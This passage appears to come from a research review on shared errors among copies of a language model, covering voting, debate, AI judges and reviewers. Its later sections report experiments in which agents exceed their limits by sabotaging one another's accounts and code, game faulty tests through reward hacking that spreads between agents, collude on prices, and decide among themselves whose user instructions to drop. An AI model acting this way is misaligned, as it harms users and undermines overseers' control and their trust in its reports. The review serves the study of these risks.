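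With the correction, greater distance correlated with fewer shared wrong answers on all ten benchmarks Tieman and Markou tried. The average correlation was −0.22 (interval −0.31 to −0.12) after controlling for accuracy and differences in meaning. The link is weak, and it roughly halved when they used better measures of meaning. It also weakened with some common compressors, including gzip.

The measure was still useful for choosing groups. Tieman and Markou took the 200 most diverse of about half a million possible five-model groups and compared them with other groups of similar accuracy. By majority vote, the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the other groups' 12.7. They gave 72.4 right answers, compared with 71.6 for the others. The questions had fixed answers, and Tieman and Markou leave open whether the method works for agents that use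 tools and exchange messages.

### Can a mixed team beat the best model?

A group can have fairly independent errors and still do worse than its best member. Majority votes among different models often do:

| Task | Models voting | Vote correct | Best single model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
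| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The first three rows come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* and the last from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* Chen also tried all 455 groups of three from 15 models. Weaker models that agree with one another can outvote a strong one, and on average a group's vote scored 10 points below its best member on the hard test and 2 points below on the easier ones.

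These comparisons somewhat overstate how well a single model performs, because researchers chose the model after seeing the results. Qwen3-32B was the best judge on the first set of sentence pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on the second, so a company that had picked its model in advance might have picked the wrong one.

Votes among programs have done better. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reports that in Ron and colleagues' experiment with coding agents, majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites work by Nogueira and colleagues, who found that combining models made failures less correlated but improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if failures were independent. The choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the prompt.

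*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for using copies. In a mixture of agents, several models each write an answer, and another model combines these into a new answer. Li and colleagues compared a mixture of six models with six answers from the best of them, which they call Self-MoA. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers to everyday requests with reference answers, the mixture won 59.1 per cent of comparisons and Self-MoA won 65.7 per cent. The best model won 53.1 per cent by itself, but the other five won only 25.4 to 43.9 per cent, so adding variety meant including much weaker models.

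Across more than 70 combinations of models and temperatures, both higher quality and greater diversity improved the final answers, but quality mattered more on all three benchmarks. On a test of reasoning about code, raising quality by one standard deviation added 4.5 points, compared with 1.4 points for the same increase in diversity.

Chen tested the same idea with models of roughly equal quality. Chen compared answers from six models, with accuracies between 74 and 86.5 per cent, to repeated answers from the single best model. When each group had three answers, the mixed group scored 2.7 points higher on average. Chen divided the answers into samples in 60 different ways, and the advantage ranged from 1 to 5 points. On mathematics, where the different models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was 2 points and could have been due to chance.

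The two results are compatible, since mixing models lowers quality only slightly when they are similarly good. But a mixture of similarly good models doesn't always beat copies of one. Li and colleagues combined a Llama model and a Qwen model that each scored about 66 per cent on an exam. Combining six Qwen answers produced a final score of 69.0 per cent, compared with 71.3 for six Llama answers and 70.7 for three of each. The mixture scored higher than the average of the two teams of copies but lower than the Llama team.

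Fortuna and Bertalanič found the same pattern in their estimates. Mixtures of five similarly accurate models had 6.6 per cent less error than teams of copies of those models, yet none of 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than the team of copies of the best model. Littlewood and Miller's theory allows for this outcome. Mixing is therefore a good precaution for a company that doesn't know which model is best for its work, though a company that does know may do better with copies of that model.

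The rule for combining answers also matters. In the test of Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent. A correct answer is lost in a majority vote if only one model gives it. With the invoice checkers, a single objection is enough to block an invoice, so a forgery is caught if any model spots it. This also causes more false alarms, because any model can wrongly block a genuine invoice.

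### How to test candidate models for shared errors

A company choosing a second invoice checker should compare each candidate with a second copy of the model it already uses. Suppose it has 500 old forgeries. Model A misses 50 of them, and when the company runs A twice, both runs miss the same 40. Model B misses 60, but A and B both miss only 15. Model C misses 50, and A and C both miss 35. B is the best partner for A, even though it misses the most forgeries on its own. C's small advantage over another copy of A could easily be luck. The company also needs to run every pair on genuine invoices, to make sure that B doesn't catch forgeries just by flagging too many invoices.

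The company should test the checkers on the same kind of task they will do in practice. If they will write free-form reports, a multiple-choice test could hide the cases they all get wrong. For this decision, the company should not adjust its figures for how hard each forgery is to detect, because it needs to know how many forgeries will get through. If all the pairs miss the same forgeries, the company can then investigate whether those are hard for every model or only for the ones it tried.

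For groups of more than two models, testing pairs is not enough, because pairwise figures don't determine how often the whole group fails. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) describes a method that builds a group one model at a time, each time adding the model whose answers give the most new information about the correct answer. A very accurate model adds little if it nearly always agrees with one already in the group. With the same number of model calls, the method beat the alternatives it was compared with on medical questions, general exam questions and film reviews. However a company chooses its group, it should test the final group on cases not used to choose it, and compare it with the best single model on the same cases.

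Companies that have few cases with known answers can use a partial test from Gorbett and colleagues that needs none. The tester picks two statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72," and asks each model about them separately. If two models each accept both statements, they have made the same mistake, and the tester doesn't need to know which statement is false. For invoices, the statements could be that the bank details match the supplier's record and that they do not.

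This gives only a minimum for shared errors, because two models that both accept the false statement and reject the true one look the same as two models that are right. When Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the test caught between 30 and 78 per cent of the shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the dataset. Many shared contradictions are a good reason to reject a pair, but finding none doesn't show that the pair is safe. Tieman and Markou's compression measure also needs no answer key, and could help a company draw up a shortlist before it pays experts to label cases.

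## Do copies catch one another's mistakes?

Copies of a model don't always make the same mistakes, so one copy may get right what another got wrong. Whether the group benefits depends on how it combines their answers. The copies can vote, they can discuss the question and revise their answers, or one can review another's work.

### Voting

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70 per cent of the time. If five voters with that accuracy made independent errors, the majority would be right with probability

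10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ = 0.837,

where the terms are the chances that exactly three, four or five voters are right.

Now suppose the model is right 95 per cent of the time on 60 per cent of questions, and 32.5 per cent of the time on the rest. Its average is still 70 per cent. A majority of five copies is right 99.88 per cent of the time on the easier questions but only 19.77 per cent of the time on the harder ones, which gives

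0.6 × 0.9988 + 0.4 × 0.1977 = 0.678.

A vote among five copies is less accurate overall than a single copy. Voting raises accuracy by about 5 points on the easier questions but lowers it by almost 13 on the harder ones. Adding more copies reduces overall accuracy further, and a very large group would be right only 60 per cent of the time.

Voting can still improve accuracy when some questions are harder than others. If the model were right 80 per cent of the time on 60 per cent of questions and 55 per cent of the time on the rest, its average would again be 70 per cent, but a vote among five copies would be right 80.2 per cent of the time. A vote removes random slips on questions the model usually gets right, but it makes a wrong answer even more likely on questions where most copies share the same error.

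When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove that in their model of voting, a large enough group almost always picks the right answer if voters are more likely to give it than any other single answer. A 32.5 per cent chance of being right on the harder questions would therefore be enough if the wrong votes were scattered over many options, but not if 40 per cent of copies gave the same wrong answer.

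In one set of experiments, a vote among five copies of Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy on arithmetic from 81 to 99 per cent, but on professional medicine only from 78.7 to 79.4 per cent. This would be expected if the copies make random slips in arithmetic but share the same gaps in medical knowledge. However, the subject does not reliably predict how much voting helps, because a vote among copies of Llama 3.1 8B raised its medical score from 74 to 82 per cent.

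### Debate

In the usual form of debate, which Du and colleagues introduced in 2023, each copy answers alone, then reads the others' answers and reasoning and revises its own answer. After one or more rounds, the copies vote. Supporters hope that a copy with a wrong answer will correct its mistake after reading a better argument, but copies may instead adopt the majority answer without evaluating the arguments.

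Choi and colleagues worked out what happens if copies only count answers. Suppose each of five copies starts with a tally of 7 for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one, so it answers correctly 70 per cent of the time. It reads all five answers, including its own, and adds 1 to the matching tally for each. On average 3.5 of the five answers are right, so its expected chance of being right in the next round is

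(7 + 3.5) / (10 + 5) = 0.7.

Some debates improve the copies' answers and others mislead them, but their average accuracy stays the same. (Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale.) A vote after the debate would be slightly less accurate than a vote before it, 82.6 per cent instead of 83.7, because reading the same answers shifts all five copies in the same direction.

The result no longer holds if good arguments persuade copies more often than bad ones do, and only experiments can show whether that happens. Choi and colleagues tested five copies of each of two small models on seven tests. The table gives average accuracy for the version of debate in which every copy reads every answer.

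| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote without debate | **76.9%** | **72.4%** |

For Qwen, voting's advantage over debate comes entirely from arithmetic. On the other six tests, two rounds of debate averaged 73.4 per cent and voting averaged 73.2 per cent. For Llama, voting is still about 2.5 points ahead when arithmetic is excluded.

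Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) made the comparison fairer in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* by matching the number of answers. Three copies that debate for three rounds write nine answers, so the researchers compared the debate with a vote among nine separate answers from the same model. The table gives average accuracy for 23 open models.

| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
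| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic knowledge | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

The two methods differ clearly only in the common-sense result, where voting did better. Debate also processed 3.4 times as much text, because the copies read one another's answers in every round.

The copies corrected some mistakes. An agent changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6 per cent of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0 per cent. A copy that simply joined the majority would also gain more right answers than it lost if majorities were usually right, so these figures don't show that the copies judged the arguments well. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange of answers.

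Teams of different models overturned 63.7 per cent of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9 per cent for teams of copies. But a vote among nine separate answers from the same mixture of models scored higher than the mixed debate, at 89.4 per cent against 88.4 per cent on average over 80 teams. The mixed teams therefore benefited from having several models rather than from debate.

Ferreira and colleagues also found a fault that may have distorted other comparisons. Some models wrote so much during the debate that they had no room left in their context for a final answer, and the scoring program counted the missing answer as wrong. In one comparison, correcting this reduced debate's deficit against voting from 1.8 points to almost nothing.

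In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared debate among ten copies of a small model with a control in which each copy revised its own answer without seeing the others'. Debate took 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as the control and was never more accurate. In some set-ups, copies adopted the most common answer up to 85.5 per cent of the time, and conformity was already high when each copy saw only two others. In the worst case, the final vote scored 32.3 points lower than the team would have scored by choosing a right answer whenever any copy had one.

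Other results favour debate. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a slight average advantage over voting, with many wins and losses that cancel out. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one of them instructed to mislead the rest, reached 74.0 per cent accuracy by debate, compared with 67.6 for the kind of market described earlier and 70.2 for a single agent. With eight misleading copies out of ten, debate fell to 50.0 per cent and the market only to 58.8. The experiment did not include a plain vote, so the 74.0 per cent may not be due to the exchange of arguments. When one agent revised its own answers for three rounds, its accuracy fell from 76.4 to 67.2 per cent.

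Most of these models are small and old. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, studied newer ones, including three versions of GPT-5.6, on 50 opinion questions. In every kind of team, agents ended with the option they had started with in more than 90 per cent of comparisons. Their tone was much easier to change. Agents reported strong agreement in 71 to 96 per cent of replies when told to be friendly, and in 10 to 19 per cent when told to be hostile. Under hostile instructions, pairs of copies reported leaning towards disagreement in 12.0 per cent of replies, compared with 43.7 per cent for pairs from different model families. Opinion questions have no right answer, so keeping the same option is not a failure here, but a supervisor can't take a fierce debate between agents as a sign that any of them reconsidered.

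### When each agent knows something different

Debate should be most useful when the participants have different information, since a vote can't combine facts that different voters hold. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents, all running the same model, that had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts shared by all four agents favored the wrong option. Each agent also had facts that the others lacked, and together these showed that the other option was right. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Anthropic ran the test 400 times for each model.

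When choosing between two options, a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85 per cent of runs, but groups on the other models did so in only 17 to 36 per cent, which is worse than chance. Human groups fail in the same way. People discuss what everybody already knows, and they either keep their own facts to themselves or don't press them once the others seem to agree. Anthropic did not test groups that mixed different models, so the result doesn't show that shared weights caused the failures.

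The test matters for the earlier suggestion of giving each invoice checker a different record. If the five checkers voted, the one with the supplier's real bank details could be outvoted four to one. Either a single objection should still be enough to stop the payment, or one agent should read all the records together.

Telling agents to trust one another more would create a different problem. In another Anthropic test, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The lying scout's reports would eventually contradict the honest scouts' reports, so the agent could in principle work out which scout to ignore. As the lies became more frequent, Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62 per cent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent. No general level of trust is right for both tests, because an agent needs to take a lone dissenter seriously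 in the first and discount one in the second.

### Judges that prefer familiar answers

Reviewing is easier than debating in one respect, because a reviewer only has to recognise a mistake. Many companies already use language models to grade other models' work. But without an answer key, the grading model has to rely on its own knowledge, and if that contains the same error as the work, it will mark the error as correct.

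Kim and colleagues measured the effect by marking models against the answers of another model, the judge. Suppose the judge is right on 80 per cent of questions and the model being marked is right on 60 per cent. Both are right on 55 per cent of questions and give the same wrong answer on 12 per cent. The marked model then scores 67 per cent, 7 points above its true accuracy. A copy of the judge with no random sampling would score 100 per cent. In their data, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same developer, and underrated more accurate ones.

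Goel and colleagues found the same tendency when judges marked written answers as right or wrong without seeing the official solution. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model scored 51 per cent. For all nine judges in the study, models that made mistakes similar to the judge's got higher marks than their accuracy explained.

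*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) ruled out the possibility that judges favour their own family only because its answers are better, by holding the answers fixed and changing the judge. Models from four families judged the same pairs of answers, and no judge saw its own work. An answer did 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points better with a judge from its own family than with judges from the other three. Adjusting for which answer people preferred did not reduce the effect. Much of it seems to come from familiarity, since judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61 per cent. The judges were also sensitive to order, and swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55 per cent of comparisons.

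Models favour their own answers too. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that, on medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even when authorship was hidden.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) disputes how much of judges' apparent self-preference is real favouritism. A judge that finds a question hard will often choose a wrong answer regardless of who wrote it, and if that answer is its own, the error looks like self-preference. The paper repeats four well-known studies and attributes, on average, 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. Half of the experiments lost statistical significance.

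The cause of self-preference matters less for catching mistakes than it might seem. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) finds that harmful self-preference persists on questions the judge gets wrong, which are the ones where a copy most needs a reviewer. Letting the judge reason before its verdict reduced the problem but did not remove it.

### A copy or a different model as reviewer

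Models miss some errors only because they wrote them. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed identical errors either in a model's own output or in text from someone else, and models often corrected the error only when the text was someone else's. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports an average rate of 64.5 per cent for this blind spot across 14 open models, and notes that adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the rate by 89.3 per cent. The models evidently had the knowledge to find these errors. A fresh copy that receives the work as someone else's might therefore catch mistakes that the copy that wrote it missed, even though both have the same weights.

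*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared fresh copies of a model with different models as reviewers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts and planted five errors in each. GPT-5.4, two Gemini models and new sessions of the same Claude model then reviewed them.

| Reviews | Planted errors found, of 150 |
|---|---|
| One by a fresh copy of Claude | 56 |
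| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 |
| Two by fresh copies of Claude | 64 |
| One by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 | 85 |

Two reviews by different models found 21 more errors than two reviews by copies of the same model. The different models still missed many of the same errors. If their misses had been independent, they would have found about 96 errors together.

Part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. On the pieces where a full comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The weakest Gemini model did no better than a copy of Claude. The table shows one of the better sets of runs for Claude, whose three rounds of reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found 45 to 57 per cent of the errors and pairs of copies found 30 to 43 per cent. A program decided whether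 a reviewer's comment matched a planted error.

The best reviewer depended on the material. On a score that combines errors found with false alarms, a fresh copy of Claude scored higher than GPT-5.4 on code (40.7 to 37.2) but lower on tutorials (24.5 to 42.1). Other models also raised false alarms that a copy would be less likely to raise, such as reporting that a real feature of Claude's tools did not exist.

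Starting a new session helped less than the blind-spot studies suggest. A fresh copy scored 28.6 overall and the original session scored 27.1, with no clear difference between them. A second review in the original session scored 21.7, significantly worse than the fresh copy, so a company that wants a copy to review work again should at least use a new session.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) agrees with Song's main result. It finds that models gain little from checking their own solutions and often gain more from a checker in another family, because models tend to accept solutions that resemble their own reasoning. To tell whether a reviewer does better because it is different or because it is more skilled, researchers would need to have a model's work reviewed by both a copy of that model and a different model, with the two reviewers equally good at finding errors in a third model's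 work. Neither Song's experiment nor the comparison of judges does this. The evidence that a different model reviews better is therefore good for judging answers but only suggestive for finding errors.

### Errors that pass down a chain

In many systems, one agent plans the work, another carries it out and a critic checks the result. Barrak (2025) tested such chains on multiple-choice questions in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*. In the simplest version, each agent received the question and the previous agent's answer. The table shows results for logic questions.

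| Model | Alone | Three copies in a chain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.5% | 71.5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5% | 81.3% |

Having two extra copies of Claude review every answer made almost no difference. Using a different model as the reviewer could make results much worse. Gemini alone answered 99.2 per cent of programming questions correctly, but a chain of two Gemini agents followed by GPT-4o scored 71.7 per cent, because GPT-4o, the weaker model, replaced right answers with wrong ones. When Barrak made the agents pass on their work in a fixed, validated format, the same chain scored 98.4 per cent, so the drop came partly from how the agents handed over their answers.

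A critic may also miss an error because it has nothing to check the text against. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes a chain of researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer agents in which the researcher reports a company's cost of goods as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. Each later agent receives only the previous agent's text, so the false figure looks like any other to the reviewer, which has no source documents to compare it with. Using another developer's model as the reviewer would not help here, but giving a copy of the researcher the company's accounts probably would.

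*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs of agent systems and found a median of five recorded steps between the original error and the first visible symptom. Typically, one agent formed a false belief and passed it to another, which acted on it. In one group of runs, made-up facts surfaced after a median of five steps and misread observations after a median of 8.5. A check at the end of the chain therefore comes late, and checking observations as they enter the system would prevent more of the damage.

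### Checks that do not depend on the model

Copies work much better together when something other than the model decides who is right. Take the earlier model that is right 95 per cent of the time on easier questions and 32.5 per cent on harder ones. Five copies reach 67.8 per cent by voting. If a reliable test can recognise a right answer, the group needs only one copy to find it, and succeeds with probability

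0.6(1 − 0.05⁵) + 0.4(1 − 0.675⁵) = 0.944.

The copies and their answers are the same in both cases. Only the method of choosing has changed.

Choi and colleagues tested such a check by rerunning their five-round debates with a rule that a copy had to keep the right answer once it gave it. Qwen's average rose from about 71 to 83 per cent, well above the 77 per cent for voting. This somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because on multiple-choice questions a copy can eventually hit the right option by guessing. The rule also can't be applied where nobody knows the answer, but in programming a test can often be used instead.

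Reid and colleagues explain that a program can check the output in software and that errors come to light quickly, which is one reason agents have done so well there. A copy might approve its own faulty code after reading it, but it still sees the failure when the code crashes. In law, by contrast, a qualified person has to assess the work, and there may be no way to tell whether a long-term plan was the best one.

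The check has to be independent of the model's mistake, and tests written by copies may not be. Suppose a shop gives a discount on orders over $100. One copy writes code that also discounts orders of exactly $100, and another copy misreads the rule the same way and writes a test that expects this. The code passes that test, but running it on old orders whose correct totals the shop already knows would expose the error. Mathematical proofs have a similar weakness. A proof-checking program verifies every step mechanically, so a copy cannot overlook a gap in another copy's argument, but the program does not check whether the theorem is the one somebody wanted to prove.

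## How cheating, collusion and conflict arise among copies

Besides making the same mistakes, copies might act together against the people they work for, for example by fixing prices or spreading a way to cheat. But shared weights are only one possible cause of such behaviour. Suppose the AI agents of three shops all charge $20 for the same lamp. The agents may run on one model that tends to pick round numbers, the shops may have the same costs and customers, or each agent may be able to see what the others charge. An experiment can distinguish these causes by giving one shop a different model, giving it different costs, or hiding the other shops' prices from each agent.

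### Why copies might cooperate

The argument that copies will cooperate starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, use these payoffs:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 each | You 0, other 3 |
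| You defect | You 3, other 0 | 1 each |

Defecting earns you one point more whatever the other player does, so it is the rational choice in standard game theory. Two players who both defect get 1 each, when they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated. But if the other player is an exact copy of you, with the same instructions and no random sampling, it will choose whatever you choose, so you will get 2 if you cooperate and 1 if you defect.

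Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate. Under evidential decision theory it is, because your cooperation is evidence that your copy will cooperate too. Causal decision theory counts only what your choice brings about, and your choice doesn't cause the copy's, so it recommends defecting even against an exact copy. The question has rarely mattered in practice because no two people think exactly alike, but AI agents may literally use the same module to make their decisions, as Kundu and colleagues note, citing a 2023 paper by Conitzer and Oesterheld. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* suggests that developers could use the similarity between agents to help the agents cooperate.

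Most pairs of agents are not exact copies, so an agent may have to work with a degree of similarity, s. Suppose the other player follows your reasoning with probability s and otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 2s on average and defecting always earns 1, so cooperation is better when s is above 50 per cent. If s is instead the chance that your choices match, and the other player otherwise does the opposite, cooperating still earns 2s but defecting earns

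s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 2s,

and s has to be above 75 per cent. Kundu and colleagues found both interpretations in models' written reasoning, though the 50 per cent version was more common.

In one experiment, researchers told nine models that the other player in a game made decisions between 0 and 100 per cent similarly to them, and collected ten choices at each level. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. As the stated similarity rose, six models went from always defecting to always cooperating, completing the switch between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent but stopped cooperating as the figure rose further. In their reasoning, the models mostly aimed to maximise their own scores and rarely mentioned the players' joint welfare, so this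 kind of cooperation doesn't require copies to care about one another.

The experiment changed what the models were told but not their weights, so it tests the effect of believing that another agent is similar. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the prompt said that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. An agent could therefore win cooperation by falsely claiming to be similar. Cooperation was also much harder to achieve in a game with more than two players, so the argument may not extend to large groups of copies.

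Another way to reach cooperation works for causal reasoners too. Suppose two players each submit a program that can read the other's, and both choose "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". Both programs then cooperate. If one player switches to a program that always defects, the programs no longer match, so the other program defects too and the player who switched scores one point less. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) proves that agents can reach the same cooperative outcomes when they see only a single number for how similar they are. This setup is more realistic because companies rarely let outsiders read their agents' code or weights.

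### Sellers that stop competing

Whether cooperation between agents is good for users depends on who is involved. Suppose two delivery companies use copies of one model to book times at the same loading bay. If both copies flood the booking system with requests, both companies lose, so both benefit if the copies hold back. But if the companies are competing for customers, the copies cooperate by keeping prices high, and customers are better off if one copy undercuts the other. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties.

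Anthropic tested for collusion in groups of three to eight agents acting as sellers, which all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise their own profit. Customers buy from the cheapest seller, so any seller can gain by undercutting the rest, and competition should push prices down towards cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

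Sellers can have a reason to keep prices high even if they don't share weights. Suppose four sellers buy lamps at $10, charge $20 and split 100 customers a round, so each earns $250. A seller that cuts its price to $19 gets all the customers and earns $900 that round. If the others retaliate and everyone's price falls to $11, each seller earns only $25 a round after that. Over ten rounds, the seller that cut its price first makes $1,125, compared with $2,500 if it had kept its price at $20. The same reasoning applies to any seller that can see the others' prices and expects them to retaliate.

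In the version without a private channel, the sellers could still signal to each other through their listed prices. Matching prices are also weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement, because competition would also lead sellers with equal costs to match prices, though at a lower level. Anthropic does not give the price levels or report a comparison with sellers running on different models. The experiment therefore shows that copies will collude, but not that they collude more readily than other agents.

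### Copies that turn on one another

Anthropic also had agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and let them communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their overall rewards. With the payoffs above, an agent that defects against a cooperating partner gets 3 for that round instead of 2. If its partner is a copy that also defects, each gets 1. Copies can predict one another, but this helps them cooperate only if they take it into account when they choose.

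Copies can also come into conflict because their users want different things. In another Anthropic experiment, three copies of one model had instructions to rewrite the same program on a shared computer, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at the start. With every model Anthropic tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, repeatedly shut down one another's programs and disguised their own code as another agent's.

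Anthropic ran the four-hour experiment 120 times for each model. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98 per cent of runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. In many of the successful runs, the agents realised that the others simply had conflicting instructions, so they removed their harmful code, apologised in notes and asked a human to decide.

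These copies had identical weights but different aims, because each copy's aim came from its instructions. The weights affected how the conflict ended, since different models produced very different results in the same situation. Greater skill did not lead only to peace, as agents running on the two Mythos models often locked the others out before making a truce. Each run used only one model, so the experiment doesn't show whether copies make peace more easily with one another than with agents running on a different model.

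A truce between agents may not be what their users wanted either. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a contest between their versions of the program and keep the one that performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losers accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had set them. In other cases the agents asked a human to decide, but here they decided among themselves whose instructions to follow.

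### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes the most detailed test of contact. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. Vaid ran 17 experiments in which agents solved programming problems, and one of the tests for each problem expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. An agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test, but the instructions forbade writing code that produced the wrong answer just to pass.

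The first 14 experiments all used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code, marked as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it did not. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty, because the team's instructions included a sentence stating that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record without the sentence. The agents in the first round had seen no one else cheat, so this part of the cheating came from their situation and not from contact with other agents.

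Seeing a teammate cheat had a much larger effect. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those whose record contained only honest work. Both groups had the same weights and the same rule against cheating.

In later experiments, Vaid showed accepted cheats to other models as well. The table gives the share of agents that cheated, out of 78 in each case. Luna's starting figure is high because of the sentence about acceptance.

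| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Cheating can therefore spread between agents with different weights, but the weights affect how likely an agent is to copy it. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid also cites an experiment by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so which models resist may depend on the setting.

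If some models resist a cheat, a mixed team might slow its spread, as a mixture of operating systems can slow a computer worm. Vaid did not test this directly. The other models saw records prepared in advance, and no experiment compared a working team of copies with one of different models.

Some agents copied cheats that had already been caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Other agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the faulty test. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help.

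Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were also more likely to cheat on new work. When they went on to a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record, 70 per cent of them cheated, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh copy took over the second problem with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. The weights were the same throughout, so most of the effect came from the conversation and disappeared without it. A company that finds one of its agents cheating may therefore be able to reduce further cheating considerably by starting a new session, as long as the new agent can't read the old one's work.

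Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating would spread from a single agent. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, but not whether it had been accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round, and another 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12 per cent were cheating after three rounds. On a second problem, none of the agents cheated.

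The gap between 44 and 2 per cent may overstate the influence of a cheating neighbour. Except for the neighbours of the planted cheater, agents were not randomly assigned a cheating neighbour, and agents with one became more common in later rounds. By then agents had also watched honest neighbours fail repeatedly, and in a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail was enough to raise cheating from 0 to 14 per cent. The 94 per cent result partly shares this weakness, because those agents saw real teammates' work. But Vaid confirmed it in experiments that gave some agents a record containing a cheat and others a record without one.

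### Agreeing when there is no right answer

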